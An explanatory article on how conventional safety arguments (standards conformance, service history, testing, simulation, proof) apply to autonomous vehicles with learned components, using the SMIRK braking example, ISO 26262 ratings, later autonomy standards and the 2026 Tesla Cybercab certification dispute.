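# Conventional safety arguments for autonomous systems and their pitfalls

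## What a safety case is and what changes when a system learns

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. Anyone who puts an aircraft, medical device, spacecraft or car into service needs such an argument, and engineers have long relied on the same few: the system meets a standard, its parts have a good service record, it passed its field tests, it did well in simulation, or a mathematical proof shows that it is correct. Engineers developed these arguments for machines that a person operated and whose behaviour was specified in advance. An autonomous system operates without a person continuously supervising it or ready to take over, and it usually contains parts that learned their behaviour from data. Only some steps of the older arguments still hold after these two changes.

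### Claims, arguments and evidence

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not brake for someone in the road. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) treats risk as the product of the two, so the most severe failures must be the least likely. For example, guidance for commercial aircraft suggests a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Because no machine is free of risk, ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where what counts as unreasonable is judged by society's moral views.

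A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". Evidence includes test results, inspection records and analyses. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. It is the easiest part to leave out, because a large collection of test results looks convincing without it. A pitfall, here, is a step in the argument that looks sound but does not support its conclusion.

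*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is a good worked example because it gives a complete safety case for one small function. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network compares the image with the training data and can block the braking if the image looks unfamiliar. The top claim is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" and the "only if" give two subclaims, each of which addresses one hazard.

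| | Hazard: missed pedestrian | Hazard: braking for a "ghost" |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaim | The detector recognises pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds | The detector rejects false alarms that do not resemble its training data |
| Limit | Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m |
| Result on test images | 3.2% | 0.015 per 100 |
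| Simulated drives | Braked in all 25, avoided the collision in 23 | Never braked in 13 |

Both results are within their limits, but the argument also depends on a driver, whom neither the top claim nor the subclaims mention. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That is reasonable for a driver-assistance function. If the same function were installed in a car with no driver, every figure in the table would still be true, but the figures would no longer justify calling it "acceptably safe".

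The case also depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which it is designed to operate. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. An operational profile describes the mix of situations a system meets in use and how often it meets each. A running child is within SMIRK's ODD whether one appears every day or once in ten years, but the operational profile would differ between the two cases. Testers have to choose a mix of situations, and any failure rate averaged over a set of images depends on that choice. The right mix is not obvious. People under 20 make up 23 per cent of Sweden's population, 27 per cent of those in pedestrian accidents and 12 per cent of those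 in fatal ones. Borg and colleagues based their mix on the fatal accidents, with children in 12.5 per cent of their data.

Engineers divide this checking into verification, which tests whether they built the system to its specification, and validation, which tests whether the specification is right for the use. Rushby breaks these into four claims. Validation has to show that the requirements match what the customer wants and that the assumptions describe the world correctly. Verification has to show that the specification satisfies the requirements and that the finished system satisfies the specification. For SMIRK, comparing the measured 3.2 per cent with the limit of 7 per cent is verification. Validation has to establish whether 7 per cent is low enough and whether eight animated figures from a simulator's catalogue can stand in for the people on a country road, and the table contains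 no evidence on either question.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. Its MCAS function pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, and Boeing first designed it to act only when both the angle of the airflow and the measured g-force exceeded set limits. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition, so MCAS relied on a single sensor. A faulty reading from that sensor appears to have caused MCAS to force the nose down soon after take-off in both the Lion Air and the Ethiopian Airlines crashes. Writing for SRI International, Rushby points out that the software, as far as anyone knew, did what its requirements demanded, but that the requirements were wrong.

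### The five arguments and the source of the pitfalls

Each of the conventional arguments answers a different question:

- Conformance to a standard: did the developers work with the rigour that their field has agreed on for such systems?
- Proven in use: has this component already run for long enough, with few enough dangerous failures?
- Field testing: has the system itself run for long enough in the real world, under conditions like those of its intended use?
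- Simulation: how does the system behave in situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for?
- Formal proof: does a model of the system satisfy a stated property in every case that the model covers?

Conformance and proof mostly support verification. A service record, a test campaign or a simulation can also support validation if its conditions resemble the conditions of use, and many pitfalls concern whether they do.

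The list comes from *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), a paper that Koopman, Kane and Black wrote for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Bristol. The paper also collects the mistakes they had seen people make with each argument. The three worked at Carnegie Mellon University and at Edge Case Research, a company in Pittsburgh. Koopman republished much of the paper as short blog entries, including *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) and *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019).

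The pitfalls are drawn from safety cases that practitioners had come across, mostly for autonomous ground vehicles, and not from a survey with counts. They therefore don't show how common a given mistake is, or whether the makers of aircraft and medical devices make it as often. They are better evidence that a given step can fail, since many of the descriptions include a mechanism or an accident that readers can judge for themselves.

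The technology has advanced a long way since 2019, but there has been less progress in arguing that it is safe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) concerns cars driven by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving actions. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still sets out gaps that engineers have to close before AI-based autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional ones.

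### What a learned component changes

A learned component is a part of the system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a written specification. Most of the difficulty comes from the missing specification. Borg and colleagues require SMIRK to identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. A human reader understands that requirement, but a programmer could not implement it. The training images set the working definition of "pedestrian", and they show only three animated figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business dress. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that participants in a week-long expert seminar described the same gap. Engineers state requirements in terms of meaning, the network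 works on pixels, and mapping one onto the other remains an open problem.

The training data determine what the component can do, including in ways nobody intended. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a training set with too few people in yellow clothing. A network trained on it might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

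Something close to this appears in SMIRK's own results. On the final test images, the detector alone produced about twice as many false alarms as the limit allowed. The second network, which vetoes unfamiliar images, brought false alarms well below the limit but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 metres. Of these misses, 2,546 involved a single figure, a male construction worker who was not in the training data. If the three figures in that test set share the close-range images about equally, the detector with its veto missed the construction worker in a little over 8 per cent of his close-range images, which is above the 7 per cent limit that it met on average.

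A neural network can also fail abruptly when conditions change slightly. An engineer who has watched a bridge carry forty tonnes can infer that it will carry thirty, but a network that recognises a cyclist in clear air and in fog may not recognise one in the conditions in between. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a light haze that seems unremarkable to a person but makes perception fail. They class it as an edge case, a rare situation that needs specific design attention and has not yet received it. Testers find such weaknesses by adding modest amounts of noise to images, but a person is unlikely to guess them from looking at ordinary pictures.

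In conventional software, an assessor can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and their tests. The aviation guideline DO-178C organises this work into 71 objectives for the most critical software, and 33 of them require people independent of the developers. A neural network's behaviour, however, depends on numerical weights, and nobody can point to the ones that make it recognise pedestrians. As a substitute, Borg and colleagues offer a matrix that links most of their requirements on a pedestrian detector to requirements on the data. An assessor can use it to check that the data requirements include images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

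Troubitsyna and colleagues argue more generally that engineers can work out what can go wrong, and so what to test, because hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones. Engineers have no comparable theory for learned models. The researchers conclude that, for now, such components belong in functions whose failure people are prepared to accept.

Fixes to a learned system are also harder to justify. A programmer who fixes a fault in conventional code can analyse which other parts of the program the change affects. Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for every input, so adding images of construction workers might also change how it responds to children or traffic cones. Koopman and colleagues add that developers have to show they diagnosed the root cause of a failure correctly, which is "no small thing" when the fix is more training.

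Troubitsyna and colleagues record the view that, because safety is a property of the whole system, a new kind of component should not overturn the way engineers assure systems. Rushby also holds that the overall method of assurance should stay the same. A designer can surround a weak detector with radar, simple rules and monitors, or have a simpler, trusted part block the unsafe actions of a complex one. This argument is correct but incomplete, because someone must still show what a given error rate in the detector means for the safety of the car, and the seminar's participants knew of no settled way to do that.

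### What removing the operator changes

Many problems in safety cases for driverless vehicles have little to do with learning. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the area had overloaded the mobile network. A driver at the wheel would have got them moving again, which better-trained perception could not have done.

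Drivers do many things that nobody wrote into a specification, such as pressing the brake pedal harder when power assistance fails or steering through a tyre blowout. Koopman and colleagues list such interventions because the safety analysis of an ordinary car may already depend on them. Whoever fits an autonomy system to the car takes on these duties, often without a list of what they are.

Drivers and pilots also keep the machine inside its limits. The usual definition of a safety case, which the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600 took from a British defence standard, covers a system "for a given application in a given environment". That restriction is harmless when a pilot can be relied on to avoid extreme weather. Without a pilot, the system has to detect that it has left its operational design domain, for example because of heavy rain on a day forecast to be sunny, and respond acceptably.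 Koopman and Widen would drop the phrase from the definition, so that a safety case has to cover what the vehicle does in conditions its designers didn't plan for. That is a much broader claim to support with evidence, but it is hard to see who else could take responsibility for those conditions when there is no driver.

Robotaxis can also cause problems for people who are not riding in them. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some vehicles had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, and then blocked emergency crews. No one showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured a person, and an analysis that counts only crashes would leave them all out. Koopman and Widen also ask how the public would respond to a technology that halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths. Total risk would clearly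 fall, yet they expect some of those affected to reject the technology, and a safety case based only on total risk would not address their objection.

The mistakes Koopman and Widen describe show that a safety case has to account for work that drivers used to do without any record of it. Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make all the same mistakes, so the mistakes are not evidence that driverless cars are more dangerous. In one crash they discuss, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The software's picture of the scene was wrong, and there was no driver to get out and look before the car moved again.

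## Arguing from conformance to functional safety standards

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A functional safety standard lists the analyses, design measures and tests that developers should carry out to achieve it. A developer who has worked through the list can argue as follows:

1. Systems of this kind are safe enough if their developers follow the standard.
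2. This system is of that kind.
3. Its developers followed the standard.
4. Therefore, this system is safe enough.

The easiest premise to check is that the developers followed the standard, because their work leaves documents behind. For an autonomous system, it is harder to tell whether following the standard is enough to make the system safe and whether the standard was written for systems like it.

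The belief that a standard makes systems safe rests on experience. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, notes that standards such as DO-178B, the predecessor of the aviation guideline DO-178C, typically specify only the evidence that developers must produce and leave the argument from that evidence to safety unstated. This does little harm in a conservative field such as civil aviation, which has adopted new techniques more slowly than other industries. New aircraft therefore resemble the ones whose failures shaped the standard. A detailed standard also sets what Rushby calls a quality "floor". A team that writes its own safety case has no such floor, and Rushby concedes that a large, complex argument can look plausible and still contain flaws.

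Conformance provides weaker support for a safety argument when innovation moves faster than standards can incorporate experience. Rushby gives the example of a flight controller that changes its own behaviour in the air, perhaps after damage to the aircraft. DO-178B requires developers to specify the expected behaviour completely and verify it, but the requirements for such a controller are deliberately incomplete, so its developers have no clear way to comply. A neural network for driving is more predictable if its developers freeze its weights before release, but its requirements are still incomplete because the training images partly serve as its specification.

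### From a hazard to development measures

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012, *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*). IEC 61508 starts from a dangerous process, such as a boiler, and a function that makes it less dangerous, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The more risk the function has to remove, the higher its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, and SIL 4 to between one per 100 million hours and one per billion.

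Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware because parts wear out at rates they can measure. Software fails instead because of mistakes in the requirements, design or code, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore assigns techniques to each level on the judgement that more rigorous development leaves fewer mistakes, but no measurement connects a particular set of techniques to a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

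ISO 26262 applies similar reasoning to cars. Engineers first define the system, such as the brakes, and look for ways its malfunctions could hurt someone. In a study of automated lane centring, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, used three methods to do this. In a hazard and operability study, engineers consider what happens if a function does too much, too little or the wrong thing. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from the ways each component can break. In systems-theoretic process analysis, they look for control actions that would be unsafe in context, even if every component works.

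The engineers then rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to be fatal.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare driving situations, to E4, for situations that fill more than a tenth of driving time or arise on almost every drive.
- Controllability is C1 if about 99 per cent of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could.

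Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. At the highest severity, S3, the levels are:

| Exposure | C1, easily controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, hard or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. Adding the three digits reproduces the standard's whole table, including the lower severities. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

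Suppose the power assistance for the brakes fails at speed. A crash could kill someone (S3), and drivers brake on almost every trip (E4). If practically every driver could still stop by pressing the pedal harder, the hazard is rated C1, and the total of 8 gives ASIL B. If hardly anyone could stop the car, it is rated C3, and the total of 10 gives ASIL D, two levels higher.

The engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal, such as "the car keeps enough braking force to stop", and every hardware and software requirement derived from it inherits the goal's level. At ASIL D, the target for random hardware failures that violate the goal is below one in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than the figure recommended at ASIL B. For software, the standard highly recommends branch coverage from ASIL B upwards, which means that the tests exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code. At ASIL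 D, it also highly recommends showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

*Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (2012) considers it a strength that the standard rates hazards separately from component failure rates, a departure from the philosophy of IEC 61508. Engineers can lower the required integrity level by claiming that the driver will cope with a failure, but not by claiming that the part rarely fails.

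Some computer scientists object to this whole form of argument. Jackson (2013), in *5 criteria for credibility*, lists "S was built using IEC61508" and full branch coverage as examples of process evidence, and gives such evidence "minimal credibility". Jackson calls arguments from this evidence arguments by delegation, and accepts them from a component's buyers but not from its makers, who can examine the product itself. One of Jackson's examples is the software of a 2005 Toyota Camry, which NASA engineers examined for causes of unintended acceleration. They found no evidence of a fault, but they did find that the code relied on a single large memory space, which reportedly ruled out automated analysis. A record of the development process might well omit this fact about the product.

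NASA's team also noted that no amount of testing and analysis can rule out every software fault, so evidence about the product has gaps too. A disciplined process is still a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it is weak support for a specific failure rate, and weaker still if the developers have never built that kind of system before.

### The missing driver

Now suppose a company buys the car with the ASIL B brakes, installs its own driving computers and removes the driver. The brake assistance is as reliable as before, but nobody is there to press harder. Because the analysis can no longer count on a driver, the hazard's controllability rating changes from C1 to C3, and the required level rises from ASIL B to ASIL D. The manufacturer's claim that it developed the brakes to ASIL B is still true, but it no longer shows that they are safe enough. The company may never notice this, because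 the assumption about the driver is built into an old rating. Koopman and colleagues call this the implicit controllability pitfall.

The blog that carries *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* lists more of the driver's unrecorded work, some of which the engineers had experienced themselves:

- pumping the brakes by hand after the anti-lock mechanism times out on a slippery road
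- finding a path after debris has badly damaged the windscreen
- bringing the car to a stop by starlight after the headlights fail at speed
- counteracting engine power that nobody asked for.

Some of these duties change form. A driverless car with its sensors on the roof doesn't need a clear windscreen, but it does need a plan for debris that hits the sensors.

Rating every hazard C3 can be too strict. ISO 26262 also considers whether other people could avoid the harm, and a pedestrian can still jump out of the way of a driverless car. An automated system might also cope better than a person, since it does not panic and an electric car can slow down with its motors. Koopman and colleagues accept that autonomy can restore the lost controllability credit if its capabilities are comparable to the driver's. The company then has to show, for each malfunction, that the autonomy detects the problem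 and that its response works with the parts that have not failed. That response is now a safety function, so it needs its own integrity level and evidence.

Passengers are a poor substitute for a driver. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) ask whether a passenger would have full emergency controls and be awake to use them, and how much credit a "big red button" deserves. They also ask whether autonomy needs a new controllability rating, C4. One argument for C4 is that C3 covers every hazard that fewer than 90 per cent of people could control, so a failure that 80 per cent of drivers could control gets the same rating as one that nobody could. Without a driver, many more hazards may be impossible to control, yet ASIL D is the highest level available.

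A company that builds both the car and its driving system can look up the old controllability ratings, but one that adds autonomy to another manufacturer's car often can't. Koopman and colleagues recommend that such a company analyse the vehicle's malfunctions afresh and treat defects reported in comparable production cars as credible, because they have already happened. Their examples include a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the car's direction of travel, uncommanded acceleration and a significant delay in braking. Even with a fresh analysis, the company will struggle to establish whether the vehicle can handle its worst malfunctions without help from the autonomy.

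The other two ratings, exposure and severity, may change as well. A robotaxi may operate through the night, when most private cars are parked, which would raise its exposure to hazards that occur in the dark. It also sometimes travels empty, which can lower severity because there are no occupants to injure.

### Standards that do not fit the system

Developers can faithfully follow a standard that is wrong for their system. Koopman and colleagues ask that the standard's domain, its scope and the level of integrity it assures all suit the system.

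A mismatch of domain arises when, for example, someone takes a laser scanner certified to stop a factory machine and mounts it on a delivery robot. The certificate may rest on tests done indoors, on a flat floor, with workers who know the machine, and without rain, kerbs or small children. A mismatch of level arises when, for example, a component developed to ASIL B is used to meet a goal that requires ASIL D. The component does not meet that goal, however well it is documented.

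The scope of the standards causes more confusion in autonomous driving. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but the pedestrian detector in SMIRK overlooked a construction worker while running exactly as its developers had built it, on a computer that had not failed. A company could satisfy every clause of ISO 26262 for that computer without reducing the number of missed workers. Such failures fall under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Separate standards are meant to cover what ISO 26262 leaves out, including UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800 for artificial intelligence in cars.

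Some car makers have relied on internal software guidelines. A public standard deserves some trust because experts had to agree on it, outsiders can criticise it, and its authors can revise it after accidents. Proprietary guidelines lack at least the public scrutiny, and Koopman and colleagues found that they often fall short of accepted practice technically too. A company can answer the objection by mapping its guidelines, clause by clause, to a public standard. The mapping will reveal any gaps, and if there are none, it doesn't matter that the guidelines are private.

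Developers sometimes also point to a recognised technology as if it were a safety standard. Examples are AUTOSAR, a common software architecture for cars, and model-based design, in which engineers generate code from graphical models. Either may be good practice, but according to Koopman and colleagues, their use has "essentially no predictive power" for the safety of the system.

### US vehicle standards and the Tesla Cybercab

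The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) were written for cars with human drivers. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* describes how they require features such as brakes, air bags and crush resistance, and set minimum performance for them. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply, without the US government approving the designs in advance. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

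The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) concentrate on mechanical and electrical matters and treat electronics only at a high level, so Koopman and colleagues consider compliance insufficient for any safety case that must cover software. The gap is much larger when software does the driving. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (June 2026) notes that the agency had not yet proposed substantive performance standards for automated driving systems. A robotaxi can therefore comply with every FMVSS even if no one outside the company has examined how well it drives.

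On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as compliant with all applicable standards, and the agency opened an audit the same day. The audit, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

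The brake standard, FMVSS 135, illustrates the dispute. It includes the sentence "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", which *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) contrasts with Tesla's open acknowledgement that the car has no such control. On 10 September NHTSA followed up with a legally binding order containing 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. By law, a manufacturer may not issue a certificate if, with reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is "false or misleading in a material respect".

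Tesla maintains that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Its detailed reasoning is not public. Lambert expects the company to argue that rules for human-operated vehicles were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself, and NHTSA has asked Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable. The agency moved the deadline for answers from 30 September to 30 October, and Tesla answered. Rivers reports that the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information. NHTSA had not announced any finding that the car violates the rules as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

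Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tried the same route in 2022 with a vehicle that has no manual controls. After a dispute of about two years with NHTSA, it agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. Axios notes that the law caps exempt vehicles at 2,500 a year. Tesla plans to build millions of Cybercabs, so it has a strong commercial reason to argue that it needs no exemption.

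Tesla's presumed defence, that certain standards do not apply to its cars, would remove legal obstacles but also weaken its safety argument, because a standard that does not apply to a car provides no evidence that the car is safe. If every rule that presupposes a driver drops out, the certificate covers the body, the lights, the air bags and the stopping power of the brakes. The remaining rules do not test the software that determines whether the car brakes for a child.

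Losing the dispute would not show that the Cybercab is dangerous either. A brake pedal does not protect anyone in a vehicle that only automation can drive, and NHTSA has proposed to drop the requirement for such vehicles. By September it had begun work on eight rule changes, which it says will remove unnecessary barriers, and it says the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2026), another of its proposals, would drop the requirement for a display that shows a driver which gear the car is in. These changes would settle whether such a car is legal, but showing that it drives safely would still require other evidence.

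### What the software measures mean for a neural network

Software standards call for developers to trace requirements, review code and measure how much of it their tests exercise. Developers can do all three for a neural network, which makes the results easy to misread.

Tracing follows the V model, a V-shaped diagram of the development process. Engineers work down the left arm, breaking the requirements into specifications and finally into code, then work up the right arm, testing each level against the specification opposite it. Koopman and Wagner point out that in a system that learns, the training data take the place of the requirements, and nobody can spot a missing case by reading through the data. People are also poor at judging which situations a network will treat as "almost the same", so they may wrongly believe that the data cover a case. A traceability matrix like SMIRK's can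 still link "detect pedestrians" to requirements on the data, but the link does not show that the images are sufficient.

A code review finds mistakes in the program that runs the network, such as scaling an image to the wrong size. It reveals almost nothing about what the network will do, because that depends mostly on the weights.

Branch coverage doesn't show whether a neural network has been tested thoroughly. In conventional code, each branch exists because a programmer distinguished two cases, for instance "if the wheel has locked, release the brake". A branch that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. A common kind of network layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative sum with zero. The program for this consists of a few loops and one decision, which is whether the sum is negative.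 A single photograph of an empty road will normally produce both positive and negative sums, which is enough for full branch coverage of the layer, even though the network has not been tested on any pedestrians. A network with random weights, which can't recognise anything, would get the same coverage from the same photograph.

Neuron coverage, a substitute designed for neural networks, is the share of a network's units that the test images activate. It at least varies with the choice of images. But engineers do not design individual units to meet particular requirements, so they cannot tell from an inactive unit which test is missing.

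Tests of autonomous systems can also be hard to repeat, and machine learning is not always the cause. Koopman and Wagner describe a path planner that generates random candidate routes and picks the best. Engineers can reproduce a result in a small test by controlling the random numbers, but in a complete vehicle, slight differences at the start can change the behaviour and make a result practically impossible to reproduce. A pass then shows that the vehicle can behave correctly, which is weaker evidence than a pass provides for the repeatable software these standards were written for.

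Autonomous systems still need the conventional standards. Becker, describing research by NHTSA and the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, notes that the safety of advanced automated systems depends in part on the foundational systems beneath them. Even a perfect driving network cannot stop a car whose brake controller has failed. Much of the autonomy software is also ordinary code, with the usual defects. Koopman and Wagner report that feeding invalid data into autonomous vehicles' software exposed arrays that were too small, stale data that the program failed to reject, and clocks that ran backwards. Such testing commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed.

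Reviews, coding rules and coverage targets exist to catch mistakes like these, and they work as well in a robotaxi as anywhere else. ISO 26262 therefore remains a sound basis for arguing about the computers, the actuators and the conventional code, provided that someone has redone the ratings that relied on a driver. It does not address whether the commands those parts receive are correct. Brakes developed to ASIL D will respond dependably even when a network has mistaken a plastic bag for a child and the vehicle is in front of a fast-moving lorry.

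## Standards written for autonomy and machine learning

Since 2020, standards bodies have published several documents that cover what ISO 26262 leaves out, including whether a car's software makes the right decisions. A robotaxi company can now follow standards written for its kind of system. These standards mostly specify what developers must examine and argue rather than how well the car must drive, so the company still has to show that following them makes a car safe enough.

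| Document | Published | What developers have to do | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Search for situations that the system handles badly even when nothing is broken | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 | 2020, third edition 2023 | Write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics | How well the vehicle must perform on the road |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Set and justify safety requirements for AI components and their data | How accurate the component must be and how much data is enough |
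| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Plan design, verification and validation for the whole automated driving system | Most numerical targets |

### Failures without a malfunction

ISO 21448 is the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A SOTIF failure occurs when a situation, called a triggering condition, exposes a functional insufficiency, which is a shortcoming in the system's specification or performance. For example, SMIRK's detector had an insufficiency in that it recognised construction workers poorly, and a worker stepping into the road was a triggering condition. Its developers could remove the insufficiency by training on more kinds of clothing, or avoid the triggering condition by keeping the system away from building sites.

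ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Before SMIRK's final tests, a man in a business suit was a known, safe scenario, and the construction worker was an unknown, unsafe one. The tests made the second scenario known, and retraining might have made it safe. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, describe the standard's goal as minimising unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. They add that neither road tests nor simulation can cover every scenario, even in a small operational design domain.

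A team cannot count the unsafe scenarios it has missed, so it needs a rule for when to stop searching. ISO 21448 requires the team to set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, say that what counts as unreasonable risk here depends on the organisation's appetite for risk. One company might accept a serious incident every million hours and another only every ten million. Both could follow the standard, although the first accepts ten times as much risk. Writing the criterion down is still useful because a regulator can then reject it.

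The vocabulary of ISO 21448 has begun to appear in enforcement. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency treated the problem as a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. In a safety case, a company can argue that it searched diligently and had not yet met some unusual situation, but not after a regulator has documented a pattern of failures in that situation. The company then has to fix the behaviour, restrict where the cars operate or defend the remaining risk.

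### A standard for the safety case itself

UL 4600 covers the whole argument that an autonomous vehicle is safe. Much of it consists of prompts about topics such as sensors, training data, maintenance, and people who behave unpredictably near the vehicle. Wagner and Carlan summarise these prompts as "Have you considered this?" Developers must address the applicable prompts in their safety case, which an independent assessor then checks.

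The list in UL 4600 partly answers Rushby's worry that a team writing its own safety case has no "floor". A company that has never considered how its robotaxi will respond to a police officer's hand signals is likely to discover the omission while working through the list, before customers encounter the problem. But the list sets a minimum only for the topics a company must address. The standard contains no driving test and no maximum crash rate, so two vehicles could both conform while one crashes twice as often as the other.

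A pass mark for UL 4600 would have been difficult to choose, because a delivery robot at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway need different limits, and a figure that suits today's robotaxis could be too lax in five years. Leaving the figure out lets the standard cover all of them, but makes the assessor's judgement decisive. Users of the framework that Wagner and Carlan built for writing UL 4600 safety cases have to tailor it to their own risk criteria, deployment goals, technology and intended uses. Wagner and Carlan both worked at Edge Case Research, which had helped to write the standard, so their confidence in the approach is not independent evidence that it works.

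They do not allow a company to set low quality goals for its first release on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. They also warn that a safety case that no longer matches the current software gives a false sense of safety, so developers have to revise it after every safety-relevant change. Conformance is therefore a continuing task for a fleet that receives frequent updates, and an assessment supports only the version that the assessor examined.

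ISO/TS 5083 is closer to an engineering guide. It describes the steps for developing and validating a car that drives itself for all or part of a journey, and connects the work on malfunctions, insufficient performance and cybersecurity. A company that follows it has better grounds for claiming that its departments did not overlook any of these disciplines. The evidence that the car drives well still has to come from the company's tests and analyses.

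### What "sufficiently complete" data would mean

A separate document, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses learned components. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard. ISO has also considered a second part with general requirements, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), but by March 2026 the proposal had the stage code for abandoned projects.

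The draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 covers the whole life of a data set. Developers analyse how the data could lead to unsafe behaviour, write requirements for it, then collect, check and maintain it. The draft also includes an example safety argument for supervised learning and an analysis of where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. However, ISO states that the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most automated cars use for perception.

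Suppose a team following this approach writes the requirement "the training data shall be sufficiently complete for the ODD". The requirement sounds reasonable, and an assessor will want evidence that the data meets it.

The team might describe each image by ten properties, such as distance, time of day and clothing, each with ten possible values. Covering every value takes only ten well-chosen images, covering every pair of values from different properties takes about 120, and covering every combination takes ten billion. Each of these can reasonably be called complete coverage. Testers of ordinary software often cover only pairs because experience suggests that most faults depend on one or two settings, but a neural network might miss a pedestrian only when three properties coincide, such as dusk, distance and a dark coat.

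The team must first choose the ten properties, then decide how many examples each case needs, because 120 images are too few to train a detector. SMIRK's developers could check exactly whether their images covered every required distance, but they could not have discovered by counting distances that construction workers were missing.

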